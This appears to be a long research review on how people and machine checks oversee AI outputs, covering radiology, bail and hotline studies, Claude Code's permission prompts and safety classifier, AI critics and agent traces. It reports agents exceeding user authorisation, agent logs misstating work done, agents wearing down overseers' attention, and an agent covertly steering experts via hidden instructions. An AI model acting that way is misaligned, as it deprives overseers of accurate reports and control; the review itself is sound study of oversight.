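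However, people learn the right lesson from examining a disagreement only if the evidence shows who was right. A nodule hidden behind two ribs may be invisible to both the radiologist and the software. Lebovitz and colleagues also warn that experts who regularly change their minds to agree with the AI may pick up its errors. The case for learning therefore supports examining a fair sample of disagreements and later finding out what happened to the patients, more than it supports questioning every result and then trusting the conclusion.

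### What overseers need, and how agents wear it down

Requiring evidence and a reason for a rejection assumes that the overseer can supply them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is often false for people who supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. Their position paper draws on decades of automation research, and its slogan is "oversight degrades the overseer".

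In their view, an overseer needs to know what the agent is trying to do, what it has done so far and what its next step might affect. Psychologists call this *situation awareness*. The overseer also needs enough skill at the underlying task to recognise a mistake, and must reason slowly and deliberately instead of relying on habit.

The paper describes several ways agents undermine these conditions. They produce plans, tool calls and reports faster than anyone can read them. They ask for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they are approving. They show a recommendation before the person has formed a view, which makes the person more likely to agree. Their accounts of their own work can hide failures. Over time, people who hand over a task get less practice at it. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation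 in 1983: the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

An engineer's coding agent may generate a command to delete old records from a live database. To reject the command on evidence, she would have to open the database and know which records customers still use. After forty harmless requests in one morning, she is probably reading only the agent's one-line summary. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers take similar shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

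They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user must authorise. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that the decline will last. Much of their evidence on lost skills comes from students, essay writers and people's own reports, and none of it follows people who oversee agents over several years. Most of the effects they describe also lead to careless approval, so these effects explain missed errors better than unfounded rejections.

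A decline in rejections can also be hard to interpret. In the blood-clot study, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported in its first year and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't say whether the radiologists had learned that the tool was good or had stopped questioning it. A record of why the radiologists accepted or rejected each result might have helped distinguish between these explanations.

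Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies. Interfaces could make people record their own view before they see the agent's, or prompt them with "What evidence would change your mind?" before an important approval. Employers could plant known errors to test whether reviewers are still alert, and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They also want agents to request approval less often, to save attention for the decisions that need it.

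Urbanside partly tests one of these ideas. All its radiologists formed a judgement before they looked at the AI's, and two of the three departments still didn't examine the disagreements. Forming a view first may keep the AI from swaying people, but it doesn't make them curious about why the AI's judgement differs. Mitchell and colleagues themselves say that no single remedy is enough.

Overseers can also act before there is anything to reject. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of software developers, describes people who anticipate an agent's mistakes, configure it to prevent them, and revise its plan before it starts work. A revised plan, like an order, gives the agent more information than a veto would.

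### Accuracy and time

The Urbanside study doesn't show that questioning the AI led to better diagnoses. The researchers had no data on long-term patient outcomes, so they couldn't tell whether the two nodules Dr T added to his findings were early cancers or harmless spots that would send a healthy person for more scans. The lung specialists felt more certain after examining the AI's results, but Kahneman and Klein's work on intuition gives good reason not to treat confidence as accuracy.

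The departments differed in the disease, the images and the tool, as well as in how staff behaved. Perhaps the breast tool raised so many false alarms that dismissing them quickly was sensible. The study is good evidence that experts can use unexplained results if they have plenty of other evidence to compare them with, but weak evidence that patients benefit when they do.

The other difficulty is time. At three minutes each, 100 breast cases take five hours. Spending one more minute per case on the AI's marks would add an hour and forty minutes to an already overfull day. Lebovitz and colleagues found that using AI took extra time in all three departments, even on simple cases. Radiologists normally ask for a colleague's opinion only when in serious doubt, whereas the AI gave one on every case. The researchers suggest that requiring professionals to say why they overruled an AI might motivate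 them to question it, but leave this for others to test.

Kempt and Nagel would have a second doctor decide whenever the first disagrees with the AI. Pozzi and colleagues reject both this rule and always deferring to the AI as general solutions. The rule would also have required a second doctor for most patients at Urbanside, where disagreement was the norm. Questioning only the disagreements that could change a patient's treatment would take less work.

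Others would rather divide the work between people and machines than have them judge things together. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol call for clearly separate roles in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from a radiologists' society. Rajpurkar says that medicine is "stuck between distrust and dependence". Clearer roles would probably leave fewer disagreements to examine, though someone would still have to check the machine's work.

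### Experts who can't give a reason

The neonatal nurses would not have met a strict demand for reasons, and neither might Dr R, who could have been right about the bone ages. This is a serious objection to requiring an explanation but a weak one to requiring evidence, because Dr D could check her estimate against the textbook images whether or not she could explain the tool's error.

Lim and colleagues think a transparent AI could help such experts find their reasons. In another of their examples, a nurse has a gut feeling that a patient struggling to breathe is going into cardiac arrest. An AI makes the same prediction and highlights the breathing pattern that indicates it, so the nurse knows what to look for next time.

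They also see a danger in requiring reasons. Even intelligent, sincere people who have to justify a decision can produce a convincing story unrelated to how they made it. Lim and colleagues compare a language model that writes such justifications to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions, including the bad ones. Some of the reviewers' reasons may even come from the AI they are judging. An invented reason is worse than no reason, because a developer may spend a week repairing a fault that doesn't exist.

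On a sensible form, reviewers would therefore give evidence before an explanation. They could mark the spot on the scan or the row in the table, and tick "I can't say why" without penalty. An employer could then compare those unexplained rejections with what later happened to the patients or, if the outcome is never known, with the judgement of a second expert who hasn't seen the first reviewer's answer.

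## The view that machines should do the checking

Other people think that asking reviewers for evidence and reasons relies even more on their attention, which is the weakest part of the system and runs out faster when the form is longer. A program checks the hundredth output against the evidence as thoroughly as the first, and when it misses an error, an engineer can fix the program once for everybody. On this view, machines should do the routine checks, and people should still make the decisions that depend on what they want.

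### Approving commands in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its manual mode, it needs the user's permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because users are right to approve nearly everything if nearly everything is harmless. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, though a user may reject a sound plan because they want something else. A plan describes the work in terms the user can judge, while a command may take minutes to understand and interrupts other work.

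Sixty-two percent of users have at some point switched off the prompts or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts disabled. Without a machine check, these users would often have no check at all.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study to measure what people catch. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews commands and blocks dangerous ones, stopped 89% of the same commands.

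Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, though testers who approve commands without reading them may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers rejected only 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

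| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Stopping every command that either the testers or the classifier objected to would have caught 943, or 89.6%, which is barely better than the classifier alone. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were less likely to catch the ones it missed.

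Readers have good reasons not to take 13.6% as a general measure of human oversight. Anthropic sells the product, and says that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, so it gains if people trust the classifier. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer guarding her company's live database would probably check commands more carefully. The study also measured only missed errors, not how often testers rejected harmless commands or whether the 143 who rejected the dangerous one understood the danger.

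Data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

### Misses and false alarms

An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives both error rates needed to estimate discernment. The classifier first runs a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower stage reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic ran the system on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised.

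| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 93.4% | 83% |
| Ordinary actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Discernment (d′) | 2.88 | 3.61 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.07 | 0.85 |

The last two rows apply the signal detection formulas to Anthropic's figures. The reasoning stage improves discernment but also raises the rejection threshold, so the full system interrupts much less often and misses more harmful actions. The sample has only 52 harmful actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

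Most blocks may still be unfounded. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 10,000 actions, the system would block about 8 of the 10 harmful ones and 40 of the harmless ones, so only one block in six would be justified. That is slightly worse than Reviewer B, whose rejected emissions figures had a 21% chance of being wrong. The classifier is far better at telling good from bad, but harmful actions are much rarer than wrong figures were. A model trained on these blocks as examples of harm would learn mostly from false alarms.

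The false alarms matter less to the user. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the task, so an unfounded rejection usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. The user is the best source of evidence about their own consent. Anthropic accepts that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

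However, a machine checker is easier to fix than a workforce of 1,053 testers, who could not be retrained as quickly. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

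### Independent evidence and second opinions

Some machine checks supply independent evidence, while others give only a second opinion. A test suite runs the code and compares its output with the expected result. If a program that reads emissions tables returns 869 when the answer is 533, the test fails, however plausible the code looks. But if an agent misread the task and wrote both the program and the tests, the code can pass every test and still be wrong.

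Computer-checked proofs have a similar limit. In the language Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program checks that each step follows. The result is independent evidence because it doesn't depend on how convincing the proof sounds. But someone still has to confirm that the code states the same theorem as the paper.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mastodon, Xena says that for around 38 of 290 theorems, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code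 covered every main result, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

When one language model judges another's answer, the judge may have no outside evidence. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such methods measure models' internal states, not whether an answer is true. If training has given a model a false belief, asking it five times will produce the same mistake each time, and a model with similar training may make that mistake too.

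Researchers can measure how much errors overlap. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people, voting, were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The correlation between two judges' errors, φ, is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always fall on the same items. It was 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and 0.41 between people and a model.

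If two judges each err at rate e, the chance that both are wrong about an item is

e² + φ × e × (1 − e).

At an error rate of e = 0.35, which is close to the rates in the study, one model gets 35 of 100 items wrong. A judge whose errors were unrelated to the model's would be right on about 23 of those 35, while the people would be right on about 13 and a second model on about 9. The second model is therefore useful, contrary to the strongest reading of Liu and colleagues' argument, but much less useful than its accuracy suggests. People's errors aren't fully independent of the model's either, presumably because some questions are hard for everyone.

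Several models together can catch more errors than one model alone. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers with planted errors. The best single model caught 71.6% of the errors, and all the models together caught 83.3%. Combining the reviewers' lists also combines their false alarms, so someone must still sort through the results.

Anthropic's classifier is a Claude model that judges the actions of a Claude agent. To make its assessment more independent, Anthropic shows it the user's messages and the agent's actions but withholds the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive but wrong.

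### Critics that write out what is wrong

A machine that only blocks an output produces a rejection with no more information than a person's. An *AI critic* writes out what is wrong. Its comment can serve as a reason, and a person can check it, which is often easier than finding the flaw unaided. (Other tools trace an agent's failure back to the step that caused it, mainly to help developers with repairs.)

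In an early demonstration at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) trained language models to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a story mentions "Minecraft Steve", and the summary describes its setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention the video game setting.

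The researchers then asked people to list as many flaws in summaries as they could. Half the time, people also saw up to eight different critiques from the model. With this help, they found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Some summaries contained a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, which people found 27% of the time without help and 45% with it.

Assisted reviewers also listed more invalid criticisms. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of assisted ones, but because reviewers wrote more criticisms overall with assistance, the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.2 per summary to 0.4. This tradeoff suits an editor looking for possible problems, but not someone who rejects any summary that attracts a complaint.

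The same models also scored how likely a summary was to contain any flaw, so detecting a flaw could be compared with explaining it. The scores contained information about bad answers that was missing from the models' written critiques. In effect, a model could detect a bad answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of larger models closing this gap.

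People can also detect an error without being able to explain it. Most of the undergraduates who correctly rejected a faulty proof couldn't explain what was wrong with it. The cause may differ in models, since a model's score could reflect general features of bad summaries without any representation of the particular flaw. But an organisation that ignores every unexplained warning will discard some correct ones, whether a nurse or a model raised them.

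### What happens to people who get help

Current models write much better critiques than models did in 2022, but better assistance doesn't always improve oversight. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. One showed raters up to three candidate answers with short rationales, in random order. The other split a question into smaller ones and filled in the answers the model was confident about.

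On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unassisted people were right 36.7% of the time, while people who saw its candidate answers were right only 20.6% of the time. On questions that Gemini got wrong, the other method, using smaller questions, lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. Assisted people did better on questions that the models got right, so overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with candidate answers and to 64.5% with smaller questions. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would miss that its overseers had become worse at correcting the AI.

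Raters' accuracy on unsafe agent plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. A higher threshold for rejecting plans would produce this pattern. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused these changes.

The earlier critics may have worked better because they pointed to a possible flaw that people could check in the text, whereas a candidate answer gives people something to agree with. No experiment has directly compared the two using the same model and task, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, critics that direct people to evidence would be a better choice than assistants that recommend a verdict.

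Even a critique may pull people towards one opinion. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have settled questions that divided the original reviewers, or it may have anchored everyone to the same view. A trial with only one paper can't show which. If it was anchoring, a rejection by four reviewers would be little more evidence against a paper than a rejection by one.

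AI critics are already useful in large-scale peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and chairs preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the AI misread some equations and tables and had difficulty ranking problems by importance. In the study with planted errors, people made 80% of the comments about novelty and the paper as a whole, while the AI reviewers concentrated on details such as particular claims and the mathematics.

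*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) found a similar division in a laboratory, where a person worked with a team of AI agents on three experiments. Errors the person caught in other members' work accounted for 18% of all corrections in two experiments and 8% in the third. These errors often concerned scientific judgement or something visible in a plot. The person made only one repair and left the rest to the agents. The agents also corrected the person, who had supplied the wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten.

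### Judging without an answer key

The case for machine checking is weakest for tasks where no test or measurement can settle whether an output is good. Choosing between proposals for AI safety research is one such task, which Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied in *TASTE*. They had Claude write the proposals and asked ten experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that a researcher had confidently scored at least two points higher.

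The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models did about as well as chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

Some of the models' mistakes are defects in judging. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the set-up can also produce very different verdicts on originality.

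The researchers' judgments are an unreliable standard too. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The 77% applies to pairs chosen because someone felt strongly about them, and the "right" answer is that person's opinion, since nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. Both the researchers and Fable 5 might do better with more effort.

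Models do much better when they can run experiments and see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems with measurable scores. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts with less than half the computing time for experiments, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The comparison with *TASTE* is loose, because designing experiments and judging a written proposal are different skills. But a model in *TasteVal* can find out that an idea was bad by trying it, while a model in *TASTE* has to judge the idea from the proposal's text alone.

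## Whether people check before they reject, and whether they are right

People who defend rejecting outputs without diagnosing the error assume that human reviewers are usually right to reject, while those who want machines to do the checking suspect that reviewers barely look at the outputs. Researchers could test both claims by watching reviewers work, but most have recorded only the final decision.

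### What agreement with the AI can't show

Researchers usually measure how often people's answers match the AI's. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 emissions figures are wrong. One reviewer looks up every figure and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Another looks up nothing and rejects 20 at random, which on average removes 4 wrong figures and 16 correct ones. Both reviewers agree with the AI 80% of the time.

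An answer key shows whether someone was right to reject an answer, but not whether they checked it or spotted the error without checking. Researchers have to observe the checking to know that. This is why Blanchard and colleagues distinguish verification from *skepticism* (recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking) and from *reliance* (whether the answer affects what the person decides). They also separate attempted from successful verification, because someone can open the right document and still overlook the error.

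Their review includes cases where measuring only one of these would mislead. In one study, an intervention about sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims, so a researcher who measured only skepticism would have called it a success. In another, people choosing a car found an AI search tool more satisfying than ordinary search, even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

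The review also suggests what prompts useful checking. A standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources, probably because citations make checking easier. Explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Telling people where a particular AI tends to fail looks more promising, though few researchers have tried it. Only one of the 18 studies, a quiz with a chatbot, reports both discernment and the rejection threshold.

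### Searches, clicks and wrong answers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, recorded what people did before they decided. They gave 192 US adults, most of them graduates and none in medical jobs, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with an AI answer, links to sources and a search panel. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

All participants saw the same answer text, but each of the four groups saw different information about the AI's uncertainty. One group saw none. Another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and the last saw each word shaded by how uncertain the model was about it.

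Many people did check. When participants saw no uncertainty display, they clicked a link on 56% of questions and searched the web on 34%. The reasoning diagram reduced these rates to 32% and 25%. The researchers suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside sources, which would mean they relied on the model's assessment of its own work instead of independent evidence.

If suspicion guides checking, people should check more when the AI is wrong. People shown the reasoning diagram searched the web on 16% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones, and clicked links on 12% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. People shown the single score reported using a web search for 40% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference in the other two groups, but their figures for link clicks are inconsistent, and their table shows more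 clicks and searches on wrong answers in all four groups. The displays may therefore matter less than the main result implies.

The signal detection formulas show what happened to people's decisions.

| | No display | One score | Score for each step | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 53% | 44% | 49% | 42% |
| Right answers rejected | 18% | 23% | 18% | 12% |
| Discernment (d′) | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
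| Threshold (c) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% because it made people less willing to reject any output, right or wrong. It barely changed how well they could tell right outputs from wrong ones. The single score seems to have made people worse at telling them apart, but the groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, so this effect may be due to chance.

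Even the group that did best accepted 47% of the wrong answers, despite having links and a search engine on the same screen. One participant said they had checked carefully and felt very confident, but got half the questions right, no better than guessing. The questions were hard for people without medical training, and a relevant web page doesn't help much if the reader can't tell what follows from it.

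About three-quarters of the rejections in the no-display group were right, but that share depends on half of the AI's answers being wrong. If only 5% were wrong and people rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, about 13% of their rejections would be right. An organisation that deploys a better model should therefore expect a smaller share of its reviewers' rejections to be right, even if the reviewers are just as good.

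### Reading an agent's account of its work

Someone who reviews an agent's work has to judge a long series of actions as well as an answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a system whose agent uses a web browser for a person. Magentic-UI shows the person a *trace*, a list of the agent's actions with explanations and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

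In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong result. Most often, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened to six people, and only three noticed. Another participant was skeptical and saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it," and neither verified nor rejected the answer.

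Another participant did check, but relied on the agent's own log, which wasn't independent evidence. The log listed three items added to a food order, and the participant believed it. The shopping cart in the browser contained only two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong outputs when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted wrong outputs often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can plan sensibly to visit the right website and read the price, and still read the wrong price.

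The third study put the checklist into a new display, which linked each requirement to the relevant actions and screenshots. Twelve new people each judged eight finished outputs, half of them wrong, using the standard display for four and the new one for the other four. They had about five minutes per output and could use the browser freely. The counts below were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

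| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Correct outputs rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to reject a wrong output | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong output, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but didn't find more of them. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because people made two fewer unfounded rejections. People also became more confident in the wrong outputs they accepted, perhaps because the display put green check marks next to requirements that the agent had wrongly assessed as met. With only 12 participants, all these differences are uncertain, and the time saved could be due to chance.

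These participants were right in 26 of their 28 rejections, but they accepted 22 of the 48 wrong outputs. A developer could have trusted nearly every rejection without reading the reason for it, but an acceptance was much weaker evidence that the output was right. The two mistaken rejections took about two and a half minutes on average, less than the other decisions, and the participants rated their confidence in them at 1.5 out of 7. Two cases are too few to prove anything, but these look like hunches, and a confidence rating next to each rejection would have marked them as doubtful.

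Participants caught 54% of the wrong outputs and Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but the tasks were very different. The testers were trying to get other work done when the command appeared, while the participants had been asked to judge whether an output was correct and had several minutes to do it.

### Experts working on their own problems

People may check more carefully when the work is their own. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use Claude Science, Anthropic's agent for scientific analysis, on tissue images from their own research. All ten inspected images to assess the agent's work. None of the agent's 75 visualisations was interactive, and four biologists switched to napari, a separate image viewer, a total of 17 times to examine their data.

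One doctoral researcher asked the agent to remove background signal from an image. The agent returned the processed image but kept working, and the researcher decided to stop it "because I don't know what it's doing". The researcher then looked through the files and logs, opened the data in napari and concluded that the agent had removed the background correctly. The decision to stop was a rejection without a diagnosis, and the later check gave the researcher a reason to keep the result.

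These biologists did check the agent's results, but nobody knew in advance which results were wrong, so the study can't measure how often the biologists' verdicts were right. They were also a small group of specialists who knew their own tissue samples well and had researchers watching them.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), twenty professionals with varying experience in data science used the same agent on a hiring test from a major US company, thinking aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often split the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they got less done. The study doesn't show that delegation caused the mistakes, since people who understood the task less may have delegated more, but it does suggest that a manager who looks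 only at completed work could mistake careful checking for slowness.

A specialist's own judgement isn't a fully independent check on an AI's output. Hugie and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate in view. The experts gave inaccurate AI estimates more weight when those estimates matched their own initial errors. Someone who misjudges a case in the same direction as the AI sees agreement and has little reason to look again.

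### When radiologists rejected the AI's blood clots

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied hospital records of 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists before and after their health system introduced an AI tool. The tool reported a clot in about 11% of scans. Radiologists rejected 16% of its positive findings but only 3% of its negative ones.

The radiologists went from rejecting 30% of the tool's positive findings to rejecting 12% by the second year, but this doesn't show whether they became more accurate. The records contain the tool's and the radiologist's opinions of each scan, but no independent verdict on who was right. If 12% of the tool's positive findings were false alarms throughout, the radiologists rejected far too many at first and about the right number later. If the figure was 30%, they may have been right at first, but by the second year they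 were accepting at least 60% of the false alarms.

Published accuracy figures don't settle the matter. In earlier studies, tools of this kind correctly cleared 86% of patients who had no clot and raised false alarms for the other 14%. If about 90% of the patients in this health system had no clot, that rate would produce false alarms on nearly 13% of scans. But the tool flagged only 11% of scans, including those that did show a clot. It must have been better than the published average at clearing patients without clots, but the records don't show how much better.

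Radiologists also differed widely, with some rejecting about half of the tool's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, they can't all have been close to the correct rate. Some were probably rejecting many correct findings, or others were accepting many false alarms, or both.

Some patients had a second scan within 30 days, which offers a partial check. Among those whose first positive finding had been rejected, the tool and the radiologist agreed on the second scan that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. This is weak evidence that the rejections were right about two-thirds of the time. The percentages appear to come from only 26 patients, whom doctors had chosen to scan again, and a clot could have formed or dissolved between the scans.

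Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the tool arrived. That is reassuring about the tool as a whole but is weak evidence about the rejections, because radiologists rejected a positive finding in only 1.7% of scans. Even if a third of those patients had a real clot, and a third of that group died for lack of treatment, the death rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. That would be easy to miss against a 30-day death rate of about 5%.

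### Judges and child-welfare staff

Courts have a similar gap in their evidence, because they can learn whether a released defendant fails to appear or is arrested again, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic recommendations and human discretion*, address this problem for judges who decide on bail with an algorithm's recommendation. Courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so the judges see similar defendants, but they release different shares of them. Comparing the results lets the researchers estimate how a judge's overrides perform compared with following the algorithm.

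Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The evidence on why is only suggestive, but the better judges seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to have been less likely to overreact to striking events.

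This is evidence against treating all overrides alike, since these judges would have done better not to make most of theirs. It is also evidence against forbidding overrides, which would waste what the best judges know. A court that could identify those judges from their records might give their overrides more weight, whether or not the judges could explain them.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) identifies an algorithm's errors more directly. It studies staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline and decide which reports to investigate. A tool gives the staff a risk score for each report, but a technical fault made it show some incorrect scores. The study compares these with the scores the tool should have shown.

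Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with what the caller had alleged and with records about the family, so they didn't need to find the software fault to doubt the score. Their overrides support the view that people can usefully reject an output without diagnosing the error, provided they have other information about the case.

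However, the study judged whether a score was wrong by comparing it with the tool's corrected prediction, which might also have been mistaken about a family. The study shows that staff could resist the effects of a fault, but not that they made better decisions about children than a working tool would have. A score distorted by a fault may also be easier to doubt than a reasonable prediction based on incomplete data, which may be why the hotline staff look better than most of the judges.

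### Reasons that came from the agent

Asking people why they overrode an AI may not show who had a good reason, because a reviewer's reason may itself come from the AI. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far an agent could influence experts' decisions and what the experts would say about those decisions afterwards. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has, analysed data with Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it.

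The analysis included four decisions with two defensible options each. One, described in Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), was whether to measure a farm's success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. For each decision, a coin flip that participants didn't know about determined which option their agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) says the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other one.

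Participants matched the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had decided independently. The agent's preference for an option made participants 72 percentage points more likely to choose it than if the agent had preferred the other one. Even when participants had already favored one option, the agent's preference raised the chance of switching by 53 points.

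The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but its estimated effect was smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance. The preferences assigned for the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If the result holds up, a reviewer who questions only an agent's conclusion may be too late, because the agent has already made the choices that led to it.

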